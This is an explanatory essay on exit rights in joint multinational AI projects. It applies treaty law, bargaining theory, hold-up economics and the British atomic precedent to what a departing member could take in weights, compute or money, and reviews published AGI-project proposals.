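# Exit rights in joint AI projects: leaving with weights, compute or compensation

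## What is an exit right, and why would a member of a joint AI project want one?

In a joint AI project, several states or organisations develop advanced AI together under a treaty or contract. An exit right is a member's right under that agreement to leave on stated conditions. Treaties and business partnerships routinely include exit rights. They matter more in AI because a member may have to close its own programme to join, and may be unable to restart it a few years later.

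In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue for a joint AI project among mid-sized economies, though they know of no direct precedent at the frontier of the technology. They put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. They argue that a state outside the two leaders must either use foreign AI and depend on whoever controls it, or limit its use of AI and grow weaker. They propose that these states pool their money, chips and researchers instead. The project would have fewer core facilities than member states, so that each facility has enough talent. Most disputes over exit arise because some members would therefore host the project and others would not.

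### A hosts, B joins

In a hypothetical case, state A has cheap power and a large data centre, while state B has a national AI programme with a few hundred researchers and a model that lags behind the leaders. They sign a treaty to run a joint project. A hosts it, and B closes its own programme, ships its chips to A's site, sends its best people there and pays half the running costs. Three years later, the project has a model that neither state could have built alone.

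That model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can copy, run and retrain the model, but doing so at any scale also takes compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them. In this case, the weights and the compute are both in A. B's ministries and companies reach the model over a network link that A's engineers maintain.

Then A elects a new government, which wants to revise the alignment target, meaning the values and instructions that the project trains its AI to follow. Perhaps it wants the model to put A's law ahead of B's where the two conflict. It also wants B to pay 60% of the costs instead of half. B could have rejected such terms during the treaty negotiations because it still had a working programme of its own. That programme was its outside option, meaning what a member could get by leaving instead of staying. B has since dismantled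 it, and A knows that. Economists call A's move a hold-up, which means using a partner's dependence, after that partner has committed itself, to extract better terms.

B's dependence is enough to tempt A to use its leverage, even if A signed in good faith and discovered that leverage only later, when costs rose or voters changed their minds.

B still has alternatives. It could buy access to closed models from American or Chinese companies, though Abecassis and colleagues describe these as arriving several months late and open to restriction by the supplier. It could use open models, whose weights anyone may download but which trail the best closed ones. Or it could try to rebuild. The best of these alternatives is B's outside option, and the better it is, the more B can demand inside the project.

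Besides hold-up, B might want a way out because it comes to think the project is unsafe, badly run, or too far behind its rivals to be worth the money. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) discusses treaties that restrict AI development rather than pool it, but some of his reasoning also applies to joint projects. He expects that states are likely to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields, and so will probably prefer agreements that leave a plausible path out. He adds that a state is more likely to violate a treaty that preserves too little of its freedom to decide. In a joint project, B can do that by stopping its payments or calling its researchers home.

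The same clause would work very differently for A, the host. If A withdraws, the data centre stays where it is, and B loses the project even though B chose to stay.

### Whether, how, and with what

A treaty has to settle whether a member may leave at all, on what conditions, and what it takes with it. The terms can be generous on one of these questions and strict on another. B might be free to leave at any time, for any reason, but take nothing with it. Or it might have a claim to a full copy of the weights that it can use only with A's consent.

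The most common condition is a notice period, the time between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect. Finke recommends four months for a treaty limiting AI, because the fastest build of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, and members should be able to respond before an outsider that has started building catches up. Four months falls at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study that he cites, so it is fairly short but not unusually so. In a joint project, the notice period also gives B time to start rebuilding, and gives A time to replace B's money and staff or to move sensitive work out of B's reach.

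A treaty can also require a state to give reasons for leaving. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a withdrawing state must disclose the extraordinary events behind its decision. Such a condition can lead to disputes over whether a state has met it. Finke gives the example of North Korea, whose withdrawal from that treaty the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate.

What a leaving member carries away is the business of a take-your-share term, a clause fixing its portion in weights, compute or money. There are four basic payouts, counting the empty one:

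- Weights. B receives a copy of the model. A keeps its own copy, so the project loses no capability by the transfer, though it does lose exclusivity.
- Compute. B takes back chips, or keeps a reserved amount of time on them. Unlike a file, a chip can only be in one place, and whatever B takes the remaining members must do without.
- Money. B receives a refund of what it paid in, or a price for its share of what the project has become. Those two sums could differ enormously, and somebody has to work out the second.
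- Nothing. B stops paying and loses access.

Members can mix these, for instance by paying money in place of chips that are hard to move. Even if B left with "nothing", its returning researchers would still remember some of the project's trade secrets. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier AI development relies mainly on such secrets, since the leading labs avoid revealing crucial technical information. A would presumably want a confidentiality clause to cover them, though it is unclear how far such a clause can bind what a person remembers.

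### If the treaty has no exit clause

Suppose A and B were in a hurry, or thought it bad manners to discuss divorce at the wedding, and wrote nothing about leaving. For treaties between states the default rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). (If the members were companies, the contract and the national law governing it would decide instead.)

Article 54 allows a party to withdraw either as the treaty provides or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Without an exit clause, B has only the second option and needs A's consent.

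Under Article 56, B may not withdraw from a treaty that has no provision on withdrawal unless it can establish that the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or unless the nature of the treaty implies such a right. B could argue that states expect to be able to leave a research partnership. A could answer that nobody invests billions in a shared facility expecting that a partner may leave. The Convention has no list of treaty types that would settle the question. If B wins the argument, it must still give at least twelve months' notice. That is three times what Finke proposes, and longer than the American lead over China in AI models, which he puts at around seven months.

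B could also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. B cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. For a treaty limiting AI, Finke thinks one likely trigger would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. That seems plausible, because holding back becomes a different undertaking once another state is racing ahead. The argument fits a joint project less well, because if a rival overtakes the project, B's membership is worth less but B still owes the same money and staff. Two governments that signed a treaty to build advanced AI would also struggle to claim that they had not foreseen rapid change in AI.

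Article 62 is also slow to use. B must notify A of its claim and give reasons, then wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency. If A objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months without one, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to start a conciliation procedure. B can revoke a formal notification until it takes effect, so it could spend the whole period bargaining and then stay.

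Under Article 44 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that withdraws must withdraw from the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise, so B could not drop the cost-sharing and keep the access. Under Article 70, withdrawal releases B from future duties but leaves intact any right, obligation or legal situation that carrying out the treaty had already created. B would keep ownership of any chips it had shipped to A but still owned, and it would still owe any overdue payment from last year. Article 70 contains no method for dividing what the members made together, so the parties would have needed a separate clause to cover an asset such as a model trained on A's site with B's money.

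### Free to go, with nothing to go back to

A well-drafted clause could fix most of these legal defects. But even if B had an express right to leave on four months' notice without giving reasons, A would have little cause to worry if B got nothing when it left, because B's threat to leave is less believable the worse off it would be afterwards.

Rebuilding gets harder the longer B stays. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of hardware for a leading computing cluster will rise from about $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a single leading training run from $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. They extrapolated from past growth rates and warn that the figures are rough; some forecasts they cite put a 2028 cluster at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even at $20.6 billion, a B that joined in 2025 and left in 2028 would pay about seven times as much for hardware as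 it would have at the start. It would also need staff, and its best people would have spent three years living in A.

B never had a frontier programme, and Abecassis and colleagues argue that no single mid-sized state could sustain one without something like a war economy, so B's outside option was modest from the beginning. But even a lagging programme has a trained team, working code and running machines, which a state needs to catch up or to offer itself to different partners. B gave these up when it joined, and an exit right that includes weights, compute or enough money is an attempt to restore some of what it lost.

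### The loss of access in June 2026

A minor episode recently showed Europe the risk of this sort of dependence. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Mythos 5, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of vetted partners. At the same time it released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, for general use. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from both. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

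The order imposed a licence requirement covering any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this unprecedented. Until then, the Commerce Department had held that using software remotely, with no transfer of code or technology, was not an export.

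Accounts differ on what Europe lost. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 on 2 June, lost it ten days later and had it back on 1 July. Other reports suggest that ENISA had been offered access but did not yet have it. In Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access when the offer became public. Anthropic's 2 June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), concerned an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and new partners had to meet security requirements before they could use it.

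Access also returned unevenly. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organisations. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September, as Techzine reported in *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, but it still did not have the newer version 5.1.

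This was revocable access to a company's product, not a joint project. ENISA had not closed a programme or contributed chips, and no treaty required the United States to keep the service running. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey cite the episode to argue for a multinational partnership, whose members would have guaranteed access to their own models and a say in how the project trains them. That guarantee would be stronger than anything ENISA had. If A's government issued a similar order against the project on its soil, the order could shut out B's companies and also B's researchers in A's data centre. But A could not use its own export law as a defence, because under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, internal law does not justify failure to perform a treaty. If the breach was serious enough, Article 60 would entitle B to suspend or end the treaty, though the weights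 would still be in A.

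## How does a right to leave change the bargain inside the project?

An exit right can change what B gets even if B never uses it, because both governments judge every offer against what they would have without a deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash published what became the standard way of putting numbers on this. In his solution each side gets its fallback, meaning what it would have if the two failed to agree, plus half the surplus, meaning whatever cooperation adds to the two fallbacks. If the project is worth V to the two states together, and their fallbacks are a and b, then:

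A's share = a + (V − a − b) / 2

B's share = b + (V − a − b) / 2

Nash derived the equal split of the gains from conditions that a settlement between two rational parties should meet, for instance that they waste nothing and that parties in identical positions get identical shares. He proved that the only rule meeting all of these conditions is to pick the division that maximises A's gain over its fallback multiplied by B's gain over its own. If the members can shift value freely between them, say by changing who pays the electricity bill, that product is largest when the two gains are equal.

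Suppose the joint AI project is worth 100, A could get 50 alone, and B could get 20 alone. The surplus is 30, and splitting it equally gives each side 15 on top of its fallback, so A gets 65 and B gets 35. If B then closes its own programme and its fallback drops to 2, the surplus rises to 48 and each side gains 24, so A gets 74 and B gets 26. The hold-up has moved 9 points from B to A, although the project is worth the same as before.

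B's share equals half of V, minus half the amount by which A's fallback exceeds B's. So B gains half a point for every point it adds to its own fallback or takes off A's.

### What each exit term is worth to B

To compare exit terms, we must specify what happens to the joint model if the partnership ends. We assume for now that a technical lock prevents either state from using it unless a copy is released under the treaty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal for a project led by the United States, includes such a lock. It would encrypt the weights and use a form of threshold key sharing, in which the decryption key is split among the founding members and two-thirds of them must agree to combine their parts before anyone can decrypt the model.

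With such a lock, A's fallback of 50 comes from its own site and staff. The table applies Nash's formula to several possible terms, using invented values for the copies.

| Situation | A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B still has its own programme | 50 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| B has closed it and has no exit right | 50 | 2 | 48 | 74 | 26 |
| B may leave with a copy worth 10 to it | 50 | 12 | 38 | 69 | 31 |
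| B may leave with a payment of 10 from A | 40 | 12 | 48 | 64 | 36 |
| Both may take copies, worth 20 to A and 10 to B | 70 | 12 | 18 | 79 | 21 |

A payment of 10 helps B twice as much as a copy worth 10. Because the money comes from A, the payment narrows the gap between their fallbacks by 20, while the copy narrows it by only 10. To get back to the 35 it could have had at the start, B would need either a copy worth 18 or a promised payment of 9. A could instead pay B 9 at signing. That would avoid having to draft an exit clause, but B would have to rely on its own forecast of how badly it will be squeezed later.

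Equal exit rights can favour the stronger member, as the last row shows. When every member can take a copy, B gets 21, which is 5 less than it would get with no exit right. A has more chips, so the same file is worth more to A, and the clause improves A's fallback more than B's.

That result depends on the lock, however. A hosts the project, and if the weights sit unlocked in its data centre, A can go on using them after a split whatever the treaty says. A's fallback is then already 70, and B, with a fallback of 2, gets only 16. A clause giving both sides a copy would add nothing to A's fallback and would raise B's share from 16 to 21. B's negotiators should therefore check whether the host already has its copy before they object to an equal clause. A lock that kept A out would help B even more than a copy would, raising B's share from 16 to 26 even if B had no copy of its own.

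If the loss of exclusivity took 6 off A's fallback, the copy would be worth another 3 to B inside the project, on top of the 5 in the table. B would therefore gain from a term that hurts A, even if the term were of little use to B itself. A government that notices this will resist such terms, and it may well suspect B's motives for proposing them. (What a copy is really worth to a state with few chips is a separate matter, and 10 may be generous.)

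### When an exit payoff makes no difference

The analysis so far treats the exit payoff as B's fallback in Nash's formula. Many economists think that is often a mistake, because if B doesn't agree, it can either leave or stay in the project and keep arguing.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In the first, they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the second because the talks might break down. Each model has a single equilibrium, whose outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. But the fallback used in that solution is what each party has during the dispute in the first model and what each would have after a breakdown in the second.

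When impatience is what drives the parties to agree, the outside option principle says that a right to leave matters only if leaving would give a party more than staying. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out a simple version in which neither party gets anything until they agree. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value to both parties by a tenth. The party that makes the first offer then gets about 53% and the other about 47%. Giving the other party the option of leaving with 20%, or even 40%, doesn't change this split, because a threat to give up 47% for less isn't credible. If the option is worth 60%, the first party has to offer 60% to keep its partner, and has no reason to offer more.

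Suppose governments A and B are quarrelling over who pays, and the project keeps running badly in the meantime. A controls the machines and would get 40 if the quarrel never ended, while B, whose access is slow and unreliable, would get 10. Settling would add a surplus of 50, split equally, so A would get 65 and B would get 35. An exit payment worth 12 or even 30 to B is less than 35, so it would not change B's share. A payment worth 40 would raise B's share to 40, without half of the surplus added to it.

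B would do better to improve what it receives during a dispute. If the treaty guaranteed good access until the dispute ended, and this raised B's payoff in the meantime from 10 to 30, B's share would rise from 35 to 45. Negotiators who think exit is the only source of leverage could easily overlook such a clause.

The warning about equal rights still holds in this model. If both sides may take copies, A's exit is worth 70, so A would do better to leave than to accept 65. B must therefore offer A 70 and keeps 30. B's own copy makes its exit worth only 12, which is too little to raise its share.

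Which model fits a joint AI project depends on the dispute. A dispute over next year's budget seems likely to cause only delay, and a modest payout would probably not affect it. A dispute over whether the project is safe could end in a breakdown that neither government planned, because ministers may lose office, researchers may resign, and a rival a few months behind may overtake the project while the two sides argue. What B would have after a collapse then affects the bargaining from the first day of talks. Most real disputes risk both delay and breakdown, so the table's figures are better read as an upper estimate of how much a modest payout raises B's share.

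The bargain also depends on when a party can leave. In the simple version of the principle, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so its partner always has a last chance to keep it. Binmore and colleagues report that if a party can leave right after its partner refuses an offer, the model has several equilibria. In some, the threat "this is my final offer" works, and in others the partner ignores it. They caution that small changes like this can greatly alter the result. A notice period during which B can still change its mind resembles the simple version, because A can improve its offer before B has gone. A right to leave immediately would give B a better chance of making an ultimatum work, and would make A's response harder to predict.

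An exit right can hurt the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer values the goods. A buyer who places a low value on them can normally show this by holding out, because a keen buyer would not want to wait. If the seller can sell elsewhere, holding out becomes a less useful signal. Keen buyers then cannot always accept at once, and the seller is worse off. B may be in the seller's position when A says that it cannot make a better offer. If B is known to be ready to leave, A has less time to show that it is telling the truth.

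### What people do in the laboratory

*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared two ways of predicting a settlement. The conventional rule uses the exit payoff as the fallback in Nash's formula. The outside option principle ignores the exit payoff unless the bargainer would actually go elsewhere. If two patient people are dividing 100 and only one can leave, for a payoff of 20, the conventional rule gives that person 60 and the outside option principle gives 50. If leaving pays 60, the predictions are 80 and 60. In the experiment, the outside option principle predicted the outcomes well compared with the conventional rule.

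That is evidence that a small payout would not help B much, but it comes from individuals dividing money, and a government has voters and allies watching. People in such experiments also use their leverage less than theory predicts. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn their fallback payoffs instead of being given them. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was worth more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Even so, subjects responded too little to their bargaining position. If governments behave similarly, a habit of splitting costs equally may protect B better than its fallback does, at least until A's finance ministry works out how much the equal split costs A.

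Large payouts create a different problem because people often leave to collect them. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, Binmore, Proulx and colleagues (1995) ran a game in which one player claimed a share of a sum while the other simultaneously either made a claim or opted out. Opting out gave that player a fixed payment and the partner nothing. If both made claims and these added up to more than the sum, both got nothing; otherwise, each got their claim plus half of what remained. The second player usually stayed in when the payment for opting out was small, but frequently left when it was larger.

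The paper's explanation is that people learn by trial and error to take a large share more effectively than they learn to leave enough for a partner to stay. In the A and B case, an efficient bargain always exists in theory, because the project is worth more than the two fallbacks together. But A might still misjudge how small a share B will accept, and a larger payout for leaving gives A less room for error.

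### Who will invest, and in what

In practice, the project's value depends on what the members put in, and they will put in less if they expect to lose the benefit later. The example so far has left this out by fixing the value at 100 whatever the exit terms.

Suppose B could spend 10 on training a team to work on the project's particular software, and this would add 16 to the project's value. The investment is worth making. But if the two states will renegotiate their shares afterwards, B can expect to get only half of the gain, or 8. That is less than the training would cost, so B does not invest.

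B's position may be worse than that, since A would keep some of the benefit if B left. De Meza and Lockwood (2003), in *Appropriability, Investment Incentives and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, point out that whoever owns an asset can usually carry on with a project after the team breaks up. The departed partner's investment loses some of its value but seldom all of it. If A would retain 12 of the 16 after a split, the 10 B spends would mainly strengthen A's bargaining position, raising A's fallback by 12 and B's share by only 2.

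Economists have proposed several contracts to deal with this. The simplest fixes the price in advance so that nobody has a reason to reopen it. In *Investments, Holdup, and the Form of Market Contracts*, MacLeod and Malcomson (1993) show that a fixed price can produce efficient investment if the parties are tied together only by the cost of switching partners. If both parties make investments specific to the relationship, the contract also needs escalator clauses, which adjust the price automatically as conditions change, so that the parties can avoid renegotiating. Their reasoning draws on the outside option principle, under which a party that would lose by leaving cannot force a change in the price. For a joint AI project, this suggests a cost share tied to the price of chips and power. A could then not use a higher electricity bill to justify demanding that B pay 60% instead of half.

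*Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) examines what happens when a party breaks a contract. A court can award expectation damages, which give the victim the profit it would have made, or order specific performance, which requires the other party to do what it promised.

In their model, the parties agree on a quantity and a price before they invest, and can renegotiate later. Suppose A has promised B a fixed amount of computing time each year and has built a more efficient data centre to supply it. If it later makes sense for B to use more than that, the two must bargain over the extra time, and A has to share some of the gain its investment made possible. If it makes sense for B to use less, A can still insist on the full contract or make B buy its way out, so A earns more from its investment than the investment is worth to the two of them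 together. Edlin and Reichelstein call the first effect a holdup tax and the second a breach subsidy. The parties can choose the promised quantity so that the two balance on average, and A then invests the right amount.

This works under either remedy when only one party invests. When both invest, damages generally fail, because the party that breaks the contract gets no subsidy and would need a very high promised quantity to have the right incentive. Specific performance can give both parties the right incentives if they always split the gains from renegotiation in the same proportion and their costs and benefits meet a technical condition called separability.

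A payment on exit resembles damages, while guaranteed access or a copy of the weights is closer to specific performance. Access or a copy is favoured because both A and B invest heavily in the project, and because it is easier for a court to check whether A delivered than to estimate what the model would have been worth to B, which is likely to be disputed. Performance would be hard to enforce, though. A national court can hold a company in contempt, but nobody can do that to A's government, so B would want part of its entitlement kept where A cannot switch it off.

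A notice period can also protect investment. *Contracting on Time* (2005) models a seller who keeps investing in a relationship and a buyer who may find a better alternative at a random moment. In the model, an open-ended contract can lead the seller to invest efficiently if the buyer must give the right amount of notice before ending it. Under a fixed term, the seller invests too little if the term is too short and too much if it is too long. B is in the seller's place here, so the notice that protects B's investment is the notice A must give before ending B's access.

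The fixed-term version works only if the investor gets enough of the benefit itself and the benefit lasts long enough, which is a limitation in a field moving as quickly as AI. Suppose a partnership is expected to last five years, and obsolescence and impatience together reduce the value of an investment at a rate of 50% a year. By the paper's condition, the benefit to the partner from a little more investment must then be less than 40% of the benefit to the investor. Much of what B contributes to a shared model would fail that test, because its purpose is for A to use it too.

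Exit terms also influence what kind of investment B makes. Suppose B could spend the same 10 on general skills that its researchers could use anywhere, instead of training them on the project's own software. This adds only 12 to the project, but it also adds 10 to B's fallback. Under Nash's formula, B gets 11 from the general training and 8 from the specialised training, so it chooses the general training, and the project makes a net gain of 2 instead of 6. A right to leave with certain assets gives every member a reason to put its effort into those assets. Members who may take weights but not chips would want the model to be easy to run on their own machines, even if a design tied to A's hardware worked better.

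Owning more assets does not always make a party invest more. In the standard economic theory of ownership, people invest more when they own the assets they work with. In *Does Asset Ownership Always Motivate Managers?*, de Meza and Lockwood (1998) find that this holds if a manager can earn money elsewhere while still negotiating. If taking another job ends the negotiation, the results can be very different, and sometimes a manager with an important investment to make should not own the assets. In the general training example above, B's higher fallback would then make no difference as long as B still preferred to stay. B would get 6 for spending 10, so it would train nobody. Their 2003 paper restores much of the older conclusion for cases in which the owner keeps part of a departed partner's investment. A trained model that stays in A's data centre seems to be one of those cases.

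### Votes on the alignment target

Unlike costs, which members can split in any proportion, a decision about the alignment target may have no middle option. For example, when member A's law conflicts with member B's, the model either puts A's first or it does not. Members are likely to settle such questions by voting, and an exit right affects how much a vote is worth.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to a member who could leave, but if leaving is easy, that member may not bother to complain.

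Suppose a treaty has already fixed the cost shares, and A has enough votes to change the alignment target. The change would raise A's payoff by 12 and reduce B's by 20. With no exit right, B gets 26 from the project and would have 2 outside it. It can lose up to 24 before leaving makes sense, so it votes against the change, is outvoted and stays. If B may leave with a copy, it gets 31 inside and would have 12 outside, so it can lose only 19 and the change would make it leave. A would then fall from 69 to 50, losing 19 in pursuit of a gain of 12, so it has good reason to drop the proposal.

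A promised payment of 10 does not have this effect. It raises B's share to 36 and its fallback to 12, so B would still lose 24 by leaving, the same as with no exit right. B gets a better deal on costs, but it still has too much to lose by leaving over the alignment target. The payment moves value from A to B without changing the value lost in a breakup, while a copy reduces that loss, which makes B's threat to leave more believable. A state that cares mostly about how the project trains its AI should therefore prefer a usable copy to a payment of the same size, even though the payment looks better in the table above.

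Voting rules can give the other members some of the same leverage as a right to leave. Under Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Changes to the alignment target would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members, so any four founding members could block a change. The second test may matter more, because the United States might be able to pass the first alone. If companies, which could not vote, bought all of the 23% of equity on offer to outsiders, and only the remaining equity counted, the American share would be 52 out of 77, slightly more than two-thirds.

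A member with a veto over the alignment target could still be pressured in other ways. The other members, perhaps by a simple majority, could cut its computing time or move its researchers to duller work until it voted their way. Forethought lists building a rival programme among the threats that other democracies could use to get the United States to accept a joint project. But when they join, they promise to stop training frontier models elsewhere, which makes that threat much harder to carry out, so their votes would have to replace the lost leverage.

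Hirschman also saw a danger in easy exit, because the members who care most about quality, and would have fought hardest to improve things, are often the first to go. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which had little reason to improve because its most demanding customers could send their goods by lorry. If the state most worried about safety leaves a joint AI project, the remaining members lose their most persistent critic. Hirschman also noted that a person can stop helping to produce a public good, or a public evil, without being able to stop consuming it. If B withdraws from the project, it loses its vote, but its citizens are still at risk if A then trains a dangerous model.

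### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain once had an experience similar to B's. In the summer of 1941, a committee of British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Britain was for a while ahead of the United States. When President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that autumn, the British had the stronger programme and were unenthusiastic.

Within a year the American programme had outgrown Britain's. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a dwindling asset and that it would soon have little to bring to a merger. He was right. By January 1943 the Americans were sharing only information that Britain could use during the war, and Britain had to bargain for access to a project it had helped to start.

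Roosevelt and Churchill settled the matter in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each country needed the other's consent to use the bomb against third parties or to share information with them. The agreement also set up a joint policy committee and let the American president decide what industrial benefits Britain would get after the war. British scientists moved to the United States, and about two dozen worked at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. The agreement had no term covering what Britain would take with it if the partnership ended. Under a second understanding in September 1944, collaboration would continue after the war until both sides agreed to stop it.

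The agreement lasted less than two years. In August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred the sharing of atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. The wartime agreements were secret, and most members of Congress who passed the Act did not know about them. Congress passed the law for its own reasons, and Britain lost its access without any American government having to plot against it.

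In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb independently. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and his team reconstructed much of what it needed from memory. The Americans had kept British scientists out of the plutonium plants at Hanford, so Britain had to work out more of plutonium production for itself. It tested its first bomb off Western Australia in October 1952, more than six years after the McMahon Act. Britain gained knowledge from the joint project that no American law could take back, but it needed years to turn that knowledge into a bomb.

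Britain had another source of leverage in the meantime. Under wartime arrangements it shared in the uranium from the Belgian Congo, and by 1947 the American programme was short of ore. In January 1948 Britain let the Americans have more of the uranium and gave up its right to be consulted before they used the bomb. In return it got a limited exchange of information, which proved disappointing. Full cooperation on weapons returned only with the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, the year after Britain tested its own hydrogen bombs.

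## What do published AI proposals say about leaving?

Most published plans for a joint AI project do not specify what a member would take away if the partnership ended. Britain's wartime agreement on the atomic bomb had the same gap. Plans to restrain AI development cover leaving more carefully, and one sets out in detail what a departing state must give up.

The difference probably comes from what members give up under each kind of agreement. A state that joins a project to build AI hands over chips, money and researchers, and wants something back when it leaves. A state that signs a treaty to restrain AI keeps its laboratories and data centres but promises not to use them in certain ways. If it withdrew, it would already have everything it needed to start building, and the other signatories would worry about what it did next. People who draft such treaties can also copy withdrawal clauses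 from arms control agreements, where they are standard.

### Joint projects that also ban rivals

Some plans combine joint development with a ban on development elsewhere. An early example, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed a single, highly secure institution with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. Signatories would outlaw large training runs everywhere else and share the benefits, such as medical discoveries.

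The proposal has no terms for a state that withdraws. It covers only departing scientists, whose contracts would bar them from similar AI projects. If B left and its courts enforced those contracts, its own returning experts could not legally help it rebuild. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips to B, because it would now be a non-signatory. These rules were not written as exit terms, but together they would leave a departing state much worse off. The gap is not surprising, because Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside the legislative detail.

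The draft treaty attached to Forethought's proposal is more concrete, but it has no withdrawal article either. A new international organisation would own everything the project produced, including the models. Member states would get influence over decisions, the ability to buy frontier chips, and a share of the profits in proportion to their investment. The draft doesn't list chip access among the benefits for outsiders, so B would probably lose it on leaving.

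B would then be a non-member, and its treatment would depend on whether it was "in good standing". To qualify, a country must not have attacked a member or tried, without the project's permission, to train a model using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in a training run). Countries in good standing may buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a small share of the profits. The others lose all AI-related trade. B could therefore leave and still be a customer, but if it restarted its own frontier programme without permission, the remaining members could end that trade.

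It is also unclear what would happen to B's stake, as the draft has no rule for buying it back. The eight founding members other than the United States would hold 15% of the equity, or just under 2% each on average. If the project raised $1 trillion, the amount Forethought expects a single training run to cost by the end of the decade, an average stake would cost nearly $19 billion. If B forfeited its stake, it would be left with a share of the 10% that the draft reserves for all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. If 150 countries qualified and B had 1% of their combined population, B would hold about 0.08%.

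Without a withdrawal article, B would have to rely on the Vienna Convention. Article 56 of the Convention can imply a right to leave, but only if the treaty has no provision on termination. One clause of the draft makes the treaty an interim arrangement, with definitive arrangements to follow within five years of the development of artificial general intelligence or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If a tribunal treated that clause as a provision on termination, B would need the consent of every other party to leave.

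Members could add an exit article later, but the voting rules for doing so are inconsistent. Forethought's main proposal gives the founding members a separate say on the alignment target and all major decisions. The treaty text lists amendments as major decisions but requires only two-thirds of the votes to pass them, which the United States might be able to reach alone, so B would do better to insist on exit terms before it signs. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so the missing exit article may be an oversight.

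### What a departing member would have in hand

The plan for mid-sized economies by Abecassis and colleagues would give members guaranteed, cheap access to the joint models while they stay, and an agreement would cover the sharing of jointly developed trade secrets. It contains no terms for departure and leaves most of the design to the founding members.

The founders would also decide how members receive the models, which would determine much of what B has when it leaves. Abecassis and colleagues list licensing, deployment by a central body, open release and combinations of these as options, and assume licensing for illustration. If the project released its weights openly, B would keep them, as would everyone else. If a central body ran the models, B's access could end with its membership. Under a licence, B's position would depend on whether the licence outlasted membership and whether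 it covered the weights themselves or only remote access to the models. Founders who find a withdrawal clause awkward to negotiate could use the licence to settle much of what a departing member keeps.

Abecassis and colleagues also argue that a multinational project would find it harder than a single state to withhold its technology from everyone else, because its members' interests differ. Those differences offer some protection against a decision to hoard the models, but they would help B less if the other members agreed to pressure B.

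*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies build AGI and that governments, funds and individuals around the world buy shares in them. States don't join by treaty, so the plan has no withdrawal clause. B could leave by selling its shares, but it would get only money, not weights or chips.

A government that wants to leave might find its shares hard to sell. In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy ordinary shares, but shares with extra votes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A government with a large voting stake would therefore have fewer possible buyers. It would also get a poor price if it sold because the host government had started to interfere, since other investors would have noticed the interference too.

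Bostrom worries more about investors being pushed out than about investors wanting to leave. He suggests that the host government promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. To make these promises more believable, the company could keep data centres, and even model weights, in other countries. Those countries' governments could seize these assets as a last resort if the host broke its word. B might thus end up with chips and a copy of the model without any agreed right to them.

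B would also have less reason to close its own programme. Bostrom expects that a rival state such as China might continue its own AGI project even if it had invested heavily in an American company. A state that does so keeps its outside option. (In one version of the plan, however, the host government helps a single company by impeding its competitors, which could include B's.)

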